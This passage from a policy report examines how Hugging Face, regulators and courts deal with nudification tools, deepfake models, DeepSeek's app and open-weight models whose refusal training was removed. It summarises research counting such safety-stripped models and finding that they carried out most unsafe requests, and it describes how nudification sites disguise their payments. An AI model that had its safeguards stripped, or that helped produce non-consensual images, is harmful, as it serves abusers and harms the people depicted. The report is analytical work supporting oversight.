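Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, told Transformer that staff were always working to identify content that broke the guidelines, and asked the journalists to report anything they found. They sent links to all the models in their article, and the company removed some of the models. Several, including the video model, were still online on 24 July 2025. The company had not banned the main uploaders, and other models from their accounts also remained online.

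The company's executives had called deepfake pornography a "massively harmful practice" in *Teen Vogue* the year before, and its rules already forbade sexual content without consent. It could have applied those rules to whole accounts, but it seems to have treated each address as a separate complaint, which is a slow way to deal with people who upload in bulk.

### How Hugging Face decides what to restrict

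Hugging Face launched its model-sharing service without a content policy. According to Gorwa and Veale, its first terms of service, from May 2021, said little more than that it could remove content "at our sole discretion". In August 2022 it published rules for comments and discussions, but only invited users to suggest rules for models and datasets. In June 2023 it introduced a single policy covering all of these, announced in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023). Staff would now consider where a model came from, how its developer handled it and how people had used it.

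Gorwa and Veale point out that a moderator can judge a model by what its maker intended, by misuse that has already happened or by misuse that seems likely. Intention is the easiest to check because uploaders usually state it in the title or description, but a title like "Test model" doesn't reveal it. Hugging Face learns of actual misuse only if somebody reports it, and its staff would often have to run a model to predict misuse. The site had about 300,000 models in August 2023 and more than 3 million by 2026, according to Huang's *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), which is far too many to test by hand.

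The policy's wording is also open to interpretation. The August 2023 version restricted "content published without the explicit consent of the people represented", which a strict moderator could have applied to every adapter of a real person. Yet 404 Media found nothing in the 2025 policy that explicitly forbade models of real people. The company may have changed the rule by then, or people may have read it as covering pictures rather than models.

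Staff can take steps short of deleting a model. They can ask for warnings, switch off the feature that lets visitors try the model on its page, or restrict access to the files. Uploaders can also gate a model themselves, which requires visitors to accept its licence and share their contact details with the uploader before downloading it. Gorwa and Veale note that a licence is more likely to bind people who have actively agreed to it. Gating suits a developer who wants to know who has the model, but an uploader who wants a celebrity adapter to spread has no reason to use it. Anyone who gets access can also post the file elsewhere.

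The policy also lets the company remove a model that breaks "an applicable License". Developers increasingly attach conditions on use to their models. The OpenRAIL licences, which Hugging Face has promoted, forbid people to make realistic depictions of others without disclosing that they are artificial. Such conditions give Hugging Face a reason to remove a model that may be legal. Since November 2025, its own terms, which it changed after Australia's regulator intervened, have given it another reason to do so.

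### Three earlier removals

Hugging Face wrote its first content policy only after the 2022 dispute over GPT-4chan, so users could not have known beforehand what was allowed. Yannic Kilcher had trained the model on hateful posts and used it to run a chatbot that posted more than 30,000 messages on 4chan. The company had no conventional moderation department, so its staff discussed the case with users on the model's public page, where others could read the arguments, before blocking the model.

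A year later the company removed models that made China's president, Xi Jinping, appear to sing. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that a company co-founder took down one of them. He argued that its creator had used software whose terms forbade "political purposes", and that Hugging Face's terms forbade impersonation without consent. Similar models of President Joe Biden's voice stayed online.

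China had recently blocked the whole site, which Hugging Face called "regrettable", and 404 Media asked whether the company was favouring the Chinese president. Nothing in the report shows that China requested the removals. A host that relies on complaints will enforce its rules unevenly, and perhaps somebody complained about the Xi models but nobody complained about the Biden ones. The episode still shows a risk in using licences to moderate, because Hugging Face needed only a clause in someone else's software terms to remove political satire that American law would probably have protected.

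The removals applied to visitors everywhere, whereas China's block affected only people in China. The block didn't require Hugging Face's cooperation, but it cut off a general research site because some of its content was unwelcome. People outside China still share models by Chinese developers on Hugging Face.

The third case concerns Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model that was among the ten most downloaded on the site in August 2023. That December, researchers at Stanford University reported that LAION-5B, a public list of billions of links to images, included links to more than 1,000 confirmed pictures of child sexual abuse. The model's developers had drawn its training data from that list. In August 2024 Runway, which had published the model's original page on Hugging Face, took it down without giving a public reason. Many people connected the removal with the Stanford findings, which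 is plausible but unproven.

Programs that fetched the model from the old address stopped working until somebody directed them to a new one, which was easy because other users had re-uploaded the same weights to Hugging Face. By the time Runway withdrew its page, people had been downloading the file for almost two years. That is why Australia's regulator was concerned with copies when it questioned GitHub about Stable Diffusion 1.5 in May 2025.

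### The AI Forensics audit

Hugging Face users can also build a small web application around a model. Other people can open this application, called a Space, in a browser without installing anything. The model runs on Hugging Face's computers, and the company charges for more powerful hardware.

In the summer of 2026 the European research group AI Forensics examined how people could use these demos to make sexual images without consent. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, describe three tests:

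| What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|
| Used a language model to read the code of popular Spaces that produce images or video | 3 per cent checked the finished picture, and none checked the request or the uploaded photograph |
| Asked the models behind nine leading image editors to undress an AI-generated woman | Seven did so |
| Published their own image-editing Spaces and logged a week of requests, returning only an error message | 73 per cent of 1,081 requests were sexual |

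For the code review, the researchers collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 tasks. They reviewed nearly 500 Spaces, according to the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), so about 15 had a filter on their output. Most of those used the filter that comes with Stable Diffusion. A language model can misread code, and it would not detect a safeguard inside the image model. But the second test suggests that such safeguards were rare too. The researchers gave each model the same plain six-word instruction and did not try to get around any safeguards. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini refuse requests of this kind, according to Stan (2026) in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*.

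The third test is the hardest to interpret. About 790 of the requests, or 73 per cent, were sexual. Of these, 83 per cent sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, and 95 per cent of those people were women. About 53 of the sexual requests, or 6.7 per cent, targeted a minor. Because the researchers had not labelled their Spaces as adult, they call 73 per cent a lower bound on the share of requests to such Spaces that are sexual.

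That is true of Spaces that advertise nudity, but may not be of image editors in general. People whom ChatGPT has refused have more reason to try an unknown editor than people who want to remove a background, who already have many good tools. To protect privacy, the researchers recorded no accounts or internet addresses, so they could not tell whether a few persistent users had sent many of the requests. They also could not always tell whether the person in a picture was real. Even so, the test shows that ordinary-looking image editors on the site attracted many attempts at abuse within a week.

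Only 3.6 per cent of the requests showed a recognisable public figure, whereas many of the models of real people on Civitai depicted celebrities. An adapter takes work to train, and strangers will download it only if they know who it depicts. An image editor can alter a single photograph of anyone. A man who wants a fake nude of the British actress no longer needs the Spaniard's adapter, and he can use the same editor on a neighbour. A ban on models of named people, such as Civitai's, does not cover a general editor of this kind.

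### Closing a demo and removing a download

Most of the audit concerned Spaces, which Hugging Face can switch off for everyone, unlike models that people have already downloaded. But closing a Space leaves the model it uses available unless the company also removes the model.

Switching off a demo could still help a great deal. The people who sent those 1,081 requests used a website to edit pictures, and many probably lack the skill or the graphics card to run a model at home. If the free demos disappeared, some would give up and others would pay a nudification site.

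It is less clear who is legally responsible for a Space. The author chose the model, wrote the code and published the result under a username, so they seem to be the "provider" the European Union's ban applies to. But the Space runs on Hugging Face's computers, which could make the company a provider too.

### The company's reply and the official reactions

AI Forensics gave Hugging Face its findings before publication and included some of the company's feedback. The company's public reply is known mainly from press reports cited in Senator Maggie Hassan's letter to its chief executive, which the Joint Economic Committee published. Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image editors had adopted, and said it was working on it. It also said it was technically unable to filter prompts or scan results across the whole platform.

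This is partly true, because each Space runs its author's own code and may handle requests in its own way. But the company doesn't need to read every request to find the worst Spaces. On 5 August 2026 AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce such images. According to the group's *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the prototype identified Spaces on Hugging Face that could. An author might program a Space to recognise the test, and the company would have to repeat the test whenever an author changed the code, but this would still take much less work than inspecting Spaces by hand. Hugging Face could also require image editors to include a filter before it lets the public use them.

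Officials in three places responded within days:

- In France, Sarah El Haïry, the High Commissioner for Children, referred the matter to the European Commission, to the media regulator Arcom and to Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal content, as Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, reports.
- The Commission said it was examining the findings. Brandstätter (2026), in *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*, reports that it pointed to the Digital Services Act and to parts of the AI Act that were about to apply.
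- In the United States, Hassan asked how the company reviews Spaces, how many it had removed and how victims can report one. She wanted answers by 20 August.

No outcome from these steps appears to be public. Hassan is the committee's senior minority-party member, and the company could legally ignore her letter. The French referral may matter more. Gorwa and Veale describe Hugging Face as based partly in France, so European authorities are probably in a stronger position than Ofcom was with 4chan. Since 2 December 2026 they have also been able to use the ban on systems that lack reasonable safeguards against these images.

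### A new owner and more complaints

In September 2026 the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the site would remain open to models "from every model builder" and would not require developers to use Nvidia's chips. Huang says the site has more than 18 million users, including over 200,000 companies. The sale could give foreign regulators more leverage, because Nvidia does business in far more countries than Hugging Face and has more to lose there. It could also make the site more cautious than the law requires, because a large owner may prefer to remove a lawful model rather than defend it. Researchers would then lose access too.

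Complaints about uneven moderation have continued. In June 2026, Transformer reported that Hugging Face hosted nudification tools aimed at senior American politicians, including a former member of President Trump's cabinet. A November article on language models in the same publication, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), reported that in July the site had more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that their safeguards had been removed.

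Hugging Face's policy forbids models designed to break into computers or write malicious code. In early October the company removed a version of GLM-5.3, a downloadable language model, whose title advertised it for cyberattacks. Other models with similar advertising stayed online, and the company did not explain the difference. Stokel-Walker quotes Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing safeguards and argues that a model without them simply answers questions. That is a fair defence of a general model that no longer refuses requests, but it doesn't explain why the company left up models whose pages offered them for attacks.

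Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told the publication that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves. He was more worried about offering everyone models with the safeguards already removed. In November, the uploader of the deleted version still had another GLM-5.3 model without safeguards on the site, though visitors had to accept conditions before downloading it.

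## Nudification sites and the companies they depend on

People who lose access to a free demo on Hugging Face can still pay to use a nudification site. Since 2024, enforcers have closed some nudification sites by acting against the companies those sites depend on, but the industry has kept most of its visitors.

### How a free model becomes a paid service

The San Francisco City Attorney's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2024) describes how nudification sites work. A developer publishes a general image model, other people fine-tune it to produce pornography, and an operator offers one of these versions through a website. Customers sign in and can usually make the first few pictures for free, though some sites blur the result and charge to reveal it. To make more, customers buy credits, which the sites call "coins", "gems" or "tokens".

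Most of the 20 popular sites that Traynor, Redmiles and Kohno (2024) studied explicitly target women. Some operators may not run their own model. A lawsuit against ClothOff, one of the best-known sites, alleges that several others use ClothOff's API, which lets one program send work to another. If that is true, closing ClothOff would disable those sites too, at least until they found another model.

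### Hosting, sign-in and domain names

In July 2025 the researcher Santiago Lakatos and the publication Indicator reviewed 85 nudification sites and looked in their source code for signs of outside suppliers. In March 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, published a larger survey, *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem*. It covers 181 sites with about 40 million visitors a month, including face-swapping and image-editing sites that can make sexual pictures of real people.

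| Service | What it does for the site | Main suppliers found |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting and content delivery | Stores pages, speeds them up and absorbs attacks | Amazon or Cloudflare on 62 of 85 sites; Cloudflare on 104 of 181 |
| Sign-in | Lets visitors use an account they already have | Google on 53 of 85 |
| Domain registration | Provides the site's address | Namecheap for 65 of 181 |
| Security certificates | Let browsers open an encrypted connection | Google for about 58 per cent of the 181 |

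A decision by Cloudflare or Google could affect more than half of the sites at once. ISD found no sign that these suppliers knew what their customers were doing, and many of their services are automated or free. But the sites could quickly replace most of these services. A site that loses Google's sign-in can ask visitors for an email address, and one that loses Cloudflare can move to a competitor. ISD concludes that suppliers would have to act together and keep doing so.

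There are also fewer operators than sites. Four-fifths of the domain records hide the owner's identity, but ISD used shared icons, contact addresses and servers to find at least 12 groups of sites that seemed to have a common operator. An operator with several sites can send customers to another when an enforcer closes one, but an investigator who identifies the operator can pursue the whole group.

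### Income and payments

Lakatos and Indicator estimated that the 85 sites took in up to $36 million a year. That would average about $420,000 per site, although the largest sites probably earn most of it. The estimate is rough because the operators do not publish accounts.

Civitai lost more than half of its paying users when it lost card payments, but many nudification sites were already prepared for such a loss. According to the San Francisco City Attorney, all 16 sites in the city's 2024 lawsuit appeared to accept cryptocurrency, and seven accepted nothing else. One of those seven was the most popular of the 16, with over 32 million visits in six months. A site can therefore become very popular without taking cards, although the visit count doesn't show how many visitors paid, and free pictures may have attracted many of them.

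Some sites also take card payments without dealing with a card processor themselves. ISD examined payments on 28 of the busier sites and found card options that went through cryptocurrency intermediaries. The customer pays the intermediary by card and the site receives cryptocurrency, so the bank may not see what the customer bought. One site with over a million visitors a month recruits people to collect money through their own accounts on payment apps. At least four of the 28 accept the messaging service Telegram's currency, Stars, which people can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores.

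To stop these payments, a card network therefore has to act against the intermediaries that sell the cryptocurrency as well as the sites. That may be feasible, because an intermediary that accepts cards needs a bank. However, cutting off these intermediaries would also take a lawful service away from people who buy cryptocurrency for other reasons.

Payment companies have previously failed to distinguish consensual adult work from non-consensual sexual images. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* reported in 2023 that Stripe was processing payments for Civitai and another AI image site where people could make sexual fakes of celebrities. Stripe's rules excluded all adult businesses, and a trade association said that nearly a quarter of the adult workers and businesses it surveyed had reported a ban. A rule based on consent, like Mastercard's, would have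 better served both women in adult work and women depicted in the fakes.

### San Francisco's lawsuit

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 of the most visited nudification sites. He used California's unfair-competition law, which lets a city act against a business that breaks other laws. The sites had received over 200 million visits in the first half of that year. The complaint listed operators' addresses in California, New Mexico, Britain and Estonia, and five operators were still unknown.

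Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford University, told Fortune (2024) that the foreign defendants would be hard to bring to justice, but that their sites might be shut down even if they ignored the case. If a defendant does not respond, a court can rule against it by default. The city could then seek orders to the domain registrars, web hosts and payment processors that the site depends on.

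The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) credits some suppliers with cooperating without waiting for a default judgment. They included certain domain registrars, which sell internet addresses, and registries, which keep the master list for an ending such as .com. If either disables an address, visitors can no longer use it to reach the site, wherever the server is. By June 2025, ten sites were offline or unavailable in California. One operator, Briver, agreed to pay $100,000 and never run such a site again.

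Progress then slowed. Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, reports that by February 2026 the city had added more sites to the case, but closures had risen only to eleven. The city had served eight defendants. Two had settled, and Chiu expected default judgments against at least three others. He qualified the closure count with "at least in California", so some of the eleven sites may have blocked only Californians.

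The city has not published how long each site stayed down or where its customers went. Itai Tech, one of the defendants, was still running nudification sites more than a year after the lawsuit began, when Ofcom fined it and it withdrew from Australia. ISD found in March 2026 that one of the busiest sites listed company registrations in Belize and at an address in Norwich, England. Itai Tech's address in the complaint is also in Norwich, so the same business may be behind both.

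The complaint contains a rare measurement of how visits change when a tool moves to a new address. In May 2024, before the lawsuit, an unidentified operator moved its undressing tool to a new site and told customers that the prices and features would stay the same. The old site had 22.5 million visits in six months, while the new one had 166,000 in about three months. The old site also offered other AI pornography, so many of its visitors may never have wanted the undressing tool. Even so, the gap suggests that an operator can lose a large share of its visitors by changing address, at least at first. The new site's payment options may also have put off some customers, since it accepted only cryptocurrency and the old one had accepted bank cards.

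Legal experts told the Daily Journal that the lawsuit could lead to wider First Amendment challenges (*San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case*, 2025). Settlements and default judgments do little to resolve those challenges because nobody argues the operator's side in court. A better-funded operator could still raise a free-speech defence in a later case.

### Meta's case against the company behind CrushAI

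Joy Timeline HK Limited, the company behind the CrushAI network of nudification sites, bought advertising on Facebook and Instagram from Meta. In June 2025, Meta sued the company in Hong Kong. Because Joy Timeline is based there, Meta would not need a second court to recognise a judgment. But according to Meta's *Taking Action Against ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2025), the lawsuit aims only to stop the company from advertising CrushAI on Meta's platforms, so a win would not shut down the sites.

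Meta had repeatedly removed Joy Timeline's ads before suing the company. The lawsuit alleges that it ran more than 87,000 of them, using at least 170 business accounts and 135 Facebook pages, according to Particle.news' *Meta Sues Joy Timeline HK for Running 87,000 ‘Nudify’ App Ads*. The company kept changing its domain names, and its ads often showed harmless pictures that Meta's nudity detector would not flag. The day before Meta announced the case, Indicator quickly found 13 active ads for a CrushAI site and more than 100 for other nudification tools, and Meta removed these too.

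Meta also promised better detection and said it had given other technology companies more than 3,800 addresses of nudification sites and apps since March. Indicator still counted at least 9,156 ads for 11 tools on Facebook and Instagram between 10 September and late 2025, bringing its total for the year to more than 25,000. No result of the Hong Kong case appears to be public.

Advertising may also be a weaker point of control than these numbers suggest. ISD estimated how people reached the ten busiest sites between December 2025 and February 2026:

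- 52 per cent went directly to the address
- 25 per cent came from search engines
- 16 per cent followed links on other websites
- 4 per cent came from social media
- 3 per cent came from display advertising

Facebook and Instagram accounted for about 855,000 of 161 million visits, or 0.5 per cent. Their ads probably have a larger effect than this share suggests, because a customer who first arrives through an ad can later return directly. Search engines look more important. When ISD searched for nudification tools on Google, Bing and Yahoo, all three linked to them on the first page of results.

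### ClothOff

ClothOff has remained open after losing several suppliers. TechCrunch reports in *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight deepfake* that both major app stores removed it and most social networks banned it, but people could still use it on the web and through a Telegram bot, an automated account that makes pictures inside the chat app.

In October 2025 a 17-year-old from New Jersey sued the company behind ClothOff in federal court. She says a classmate used it to undress her in an Instagram photo when she was 14. The lawsuit also says people in Spain used ClothOff in 2023 to make sexual images of 21 girls aged 11 to 17, according to New Jersey 101.5. ClothOff told Fox News that using its service to make CSAM is "technically impossible".

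The company is registered in the British Virgin Islands. The lawsuit also names a brother and sister in Minsk, Belarus, who allegedly developed ClothOff and oversee its operations. Indicator considers their location the biggest obstacle, because even serving them with the lawsuit is difficult. Telegram may be easier to reach. India Weekly reports that the girl's lawyers named Telegram as a nominal defendant, a party they do not accuse of wrongdoing but that a court order might bind. An order to Telegram could lead to the bots' removal but would not affect the website.

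In October 2025, Italy's privacy regulator used data-protection law to order the company behind ClothOff to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Indicator reported that ClothOff's main address had 1.98 million visits worldwide that month, more than twice its monthly average between December 2024 and May 2025. The total doesn't show how traffic changed in Italy, but neither the order nor the earlier bans prevented ClothOff from growing elsewhere.

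ClothOff's operators have also disguised the payments they receive. In 2024 the Guardian traced card payments for ClothOff to a London company that seemed to be a front. The company claimed to sell products for architects and designers, so a bank that checked only its website would have seen an ordinary shop.

### App stores and seized domains

Apple and Google both forbid nudification apps in their app stores. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, found 55 such apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. The companies removed most of them, but the group could still find others in April, according to Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026). ISD's searches turned up numerous apps in March but none when it repeated them in June.

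Some apps remained under other descriptions. TechSpot reports that Chiu sent letters in July telling Apple to remove eight apps and Google to remove five, most of them marketed as face-swapping tools. He accused both companies of "aiding and abetting" the sale of illegal pornography because they processed the payments and kept a share. The letters also make it hard for either company to claim that it did not know about these apps, which matters because California's 2025 law covers suppliers who knowingly help keep such services running.

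American authorities have also seized the domain names of sites that publish finished deepfakes. *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey, describes a federal case against two such sites under the Take It Down Act. In September 2026, the Manhattan District Attorney's Office announced that it had seized the domains of 12 sites over pictures of 1,200 people (*Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*). Both domains in the federal case ended in .com, whose registry is an American company, so an American court could have them disabled even if the owners lived abroad.

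The same Act is harder to use against a nudification site that shows the picture only to the customer. The site's operator can also register a new address under the domain ending of a country that won't cooperate. But if the site in San Francisco's complaint is typical, many visitors won't follow it to the new address.

### Traffic since 2024

Nobody appears to have published a proper before-and-after study of a closure or a payment cut-off. The available counts cover different groups of sites:

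| Period | Sites counted | Visits per month |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2024 | 16 sites, San Francisco City Attorney | More than 33 million |
| October 2025 | Ten leading sites, Indicator | More than 10 million |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | Ten busiest sites, ISD | About 54 million |
| October 2026 | Ten busiest sites, Mantzarlis | More than 38 million |

The table does not establish a fall followed by a recovery, because ISD's definition includes sites that the other counts may have left out, and Indicator's ten sites in 2025 were not necessarily the ten largest. But the figures rule out a lasting collapse of the trade, and most of the biggest sites were still open in Germany and Italy when the European Union's ban began.

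Indicator's figure for October 2025 is more useful than the others because it can be compared with an earlier one. Visits to the ten sites had risen by 4 per cent in six months, during which San Francisco announced its first closures and Meta sued Joy Timeline. If most customers of the closed sites had moved to these ten, the rise should have been much larger. Those customers may have gone to smaller sites or to ClothOff's other addresses, or given up. Some of the closures may also have happened before the six months began.

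### Casual and skilled users

The people who use these sites seem to be largely different from those who run models at home. ISD found that posts on X mostly led to commercial sites, while posts on 4chan and Telegram more often led to free software that people run on their own computers. Closing a site therefore mainly affects casual users, who probably include many of the pupils who made fake nudes of classmates.

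Whether closing a site reduces harm depends on how many customers switch and how much they do afterwards. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70 of every 100 customers find another site, 25 give up and 5 learn to run a model at home. If those five then make four times as many pictures as before, the total still falls by a tenth. They would have to make more than six times as many for the total to rise. A small move to private use therefore need not cancel the benefit of a closure. In this example, the 70 who find another site limit the benefit far more than the five who go private, so closing several sites at once would help more.

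Image counts do not measure how serious the images are, which matters because a determined abuser may use a model at home to make CSAM. Closing a site can also deprive investigators of payment records like those that helped police in Operation Cumberland. Investigators could reduce this loss by obtaining the customer records before closing the site.

Skilled users can also make images for casual ones. On one 4chan board, 43 per cent of the posts that ISD collected were requests for someone to undress a woman in a photograph. The users who fulfil these requests often work for free and enjoy the admiration of others, who call them "wizards". A man who has lost his usual site could ask one of them, but he would have to post the woman's picture and wait for a volunteer, which is slower than using a website and probably discourages some people. Posting the picture can also be worse for the woman,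 because strangers see it and may make more fakes of her.

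## DeepSeek: a blocked app and a model anyone can download

Enforcers have mostly pursued nudification sites, although the models behind them usually also exist elsewhere as files. The Chinese company DeepSeek offered both a service and a downloadable model. It ran a free chatbot through a website and a phone app, and in January 2025 it published the weights of its language model R1 under a licence that lets anyone copy, change and sell them. Privacy regulators in Italy, South Korea and Germany acted against the app within months, but none of them restricted the weights, which stayed on Hugging Face.

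### Italy's order and DeepSeek's answer

The DeepSeek app sends users' questions to the company's servers, along with information about the users. In late January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked what data the company collected and whether it stored them in China. The two Chinese companies behind the chatbot had 20 days to answer and replied in two days, according to Lewis Silkin's *DeepSeek racing ahead with innovation leaving data protection compliance in the dust* (2025). They said that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them.

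On 30 January the Garante (2025) called this reply entirely unsatisfactory, ordered the companies to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation. The companies' legal argument was weak because European data protection law covers foreign firms that offer services to people in the Union, even if they have no office there. But if the companies really had no staff or property in Italy, the Garante could do little to make them obey. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, which kept most new users away. The order was addressed to DeepSeek, so it did not oblige Italian internet providers to block DeepSeek's website.

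D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation* describes the order as urgent and definitive, so it does not lapse after a fixed period. The Garante does not appear to have lifted it.

### South Korea's temporary suspension

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission got more cooperation from DeepSeek by asking. In February 2025, the commission recommended that DeepSeek pause its service while correcting its privacy practices, according to The Korea Daily's *Korea suspends DeepSeek app downloads over user data transfer to ByteDance* (2025). DeepSeek agreed, and the app was removed from the Korean versions of both app stores. PBS's *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* reports that people who had already installed the app could keep using it, and that anyone could still use the chatbot on a computer.

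The commission reported in April that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to four companies in China and the United States without telling them or getting their permission. It ordered DeepSeek to revise its policies and delete the data, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). DeepSeek had also sent the text of users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud business owned by ByteDance. The company told the commission that it did this to improve the service and had stopped on 10 April, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea data protection authority finds DeepSeek breached data privacy rules*.

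The Sun's *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension* reports that the app then returned to both stores with a new privacy policy that lets users refuse some of the transfers. No second suspension appears to have been made public. Of the three regulators, only the Korean one seems to have changed how DeepSeek handles data.

Some governments took the narrower step of restricting their own use of DeepSeek, which was much easier to enforce. Taiwan banned government departments from using the service in February 2025, and Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices a day later. Both could rely on their authority as employers and owners of the equipment, without DeepSeek's cooperation.

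### Berlin's notice to Apple and Google

On 6 May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app from German app stores, stop sending personal data to China, or meet the EU's conditions for such transfers (Berlin Data Protection Commissioner, 2025). The company did none of these. According to Matussek's *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal*, Kamp decided against a fine because she could not have enforced it in China. On 27 June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act.

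Both companies have a lot to lose in Europe, so it made sense to act through them. But the Act's reporting rule is suited to obvious illegality. Whether DeepSeek may send Germans' data to China depends on how well the data are protected there, which Apple cannot judge by looking at the app. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects that such notices could make app stores decide complicated privacy disputes, and that an app could be illegal in one member state and acceptable in another.

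Google had refused the request by September 2025, according to Pulse-Z's *Deutsche Datenschutzbehörde vs. chinesische KI* (2025). There appears to be no public record that the app was removed from the German stores or that the Berlin data protection authority took further action against the two companies.

### The same model on other companies' computers

Microsoft added R1 to its cloud service the day before the Italian order, and Amazon did the same a day later. Businesses that use the model through these services send their questions to Microsoft or Amazon. DeepSeek had also published smaller versions that run on a good home computer, which people can use without sending their questions to anyone.

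The regulators' decision to leave the weights alone therefore fitted their purpose. They objected to what DeepSeek did with people's data. Moving from the app to a downloaded copy solves that privacy problem, because an Italian who does so no longer gives DeepSeek any data.

When a government worries about what people do with a model, making it downloadable makes the problem worse, because DeepSeek can't control downloaded copies. In autumn 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks using an AI tool that relied on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) in a joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. South Korea's rules on the app's privacy policy had no bearing on that attack, however the attacker accessed the model.

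### Models altered to refuse less

Developers usually train language models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, but anyone who has the weights can weaken that training. The American company Perplexity did so openly in February 2025, when it released a version of R1 that answers questions about subjects censored in China. Most of the altered models that researchers have counted were changed more broadly, to make them less likely to refuse requests of any kind.

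In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) searched more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face for such models. They started from a small set of known examples and applied machine learning to a map of how models relate to one another, which identified 11,598 altered models. Users created 42 of these in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025. Only about one in six of the altered models carried a label warning that it was not for all audiences.

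The altered models had about 179 million downloads in total, an average of 15,461 each. The average is a poor guide to a typical model, because the ten most popular each had more than 2.5 million. The total also doesn't show how many people used the models, since automated programs may download the same file many times.

The AI security company 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, took a different approach. It searched Hugging Face for tell-tale words in several languages, examined the accounts of known producers and had a language model sort the 17,727 results. For the period from January 2024 to early March 2026, this left:

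- 3,471 original altered models
- 8,164 compressed copies, which need less memory
- 547 merges with other models
- 178 sets of training data

Producers released about 89 originals a month until November 2025, when new software made the work much easier, and about 338 a month after that. These figures are approximate because nobody checked the language model's sorting by hand, and the search missed private collections and other hosts. They also can't be used to extend the earlier study's series, because Lin and colleagues probably counted many compressed copies as separate models. Neither study measured how downloads changed over time, so the evidence shows growth only in supply.

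In tests by Sokhansanj (2025), which 10a Labs summarises, altered models carried out 74.1 per cent of unsafe requests. Refusals of the remaining quarter or so would frustrate some users, but a persistent user can rephrase the request or try another model.

10a Labs concludes that deleting an original model hardly reduces its availability, because other people have made an average of 2.4 compressed copies of each. This is true if a host removes one page at a time, but those copies were also on Hugging Face, which could delete them along with the original. Three accounts had made 52 per cent of the copies, and one of the three, with 936 copies, later disappeared from the site. A host that monitored the busiest accounts would therefore cover much of the supply with little effort, although other people could take over the copying, which is partly automated.

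The research also suggests that ease of use matters more than the number of models. 10a Labs found 1,643 programs on GitHub that used or recommended altered models. New programs became much more common from the middle of 2025, months before the surge in altered models. The growth coincided with the spread of a separate catalogue of ready-to-run models. In their instructions, 43 per cent of the programs mentioned this catalogue, and only 14 per cent mentioned a direct download from Hugging Face. 10a Labs judged a quarter of the programs openly malicious. The rest had uses that could be lawful or harmful, including document processing and security testing, so a ban on every altered model would also affect ordinary programmers.

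### Licences that exclude countries

Some developers try to keep their models out of a country themselves. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) shows that licences with rules on acceptable use are gaining share of downloads on Hugging Face from licences that don't restrict use. A few of these rules concern the user's location.

Meta's terms for Llama 4, a family of models it released in April 2025, deny a licence to people who live in the European Union and companies with their main place of business there. The restriction covers models that handle images as well as text, as the published Llama 4 models do. It does not apply to customers of a product that contains the model, so someone in Germany may use a chatbot that an American company built on Llama 4.

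The Chinese technology company Tencent goes further in its 2025 licence for the language model Hunyuan-A13B. Meta's rule depends on where the user is based, but Tencent's licence forbids anyone, wherever they are based, to use the model or its output in the European Union, Britain or South Korea.

A licence does not stop anyone from downloading a model. A developer can require people to apply for access and reject applicants from the excluded countries, but this works only if applicants give their true location and nobody posts a copy elsewhere. The developer could sue someone who used the model without permission, but it would first have to find them. It might also have to show that copyright protects the model's weights, which are numbers that no human wrote.

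Neither company has much reason to bring such a case. The clauses more likely serve to reduce the developer's legal duties, and Meta had complained in 2024 that European regulation was unpredictable. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models give developers some incentive to include such clauses. If a developer has clearly excluded the Union, a company that builds the model into a product for the European market becomes responsible as the model's provider.

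The exclusion therefore mainly deters people who seek legal advice before using the model. A European university or start-up will probably choose another model, while a hobbyist or criminal can ignore the clause at little risk. A regulator trying to prevent misuse in Europe would want nearly the opposite effect.

### American proposals on Chinese models

Chinese developers are now the leading suppliers of downloadable language models, and many American companies legally use their models because they are cheap and easy to adapt. Airbnb runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen. The maker of Cursor, a popular programming tool, built its own model from one by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to Slashdot.

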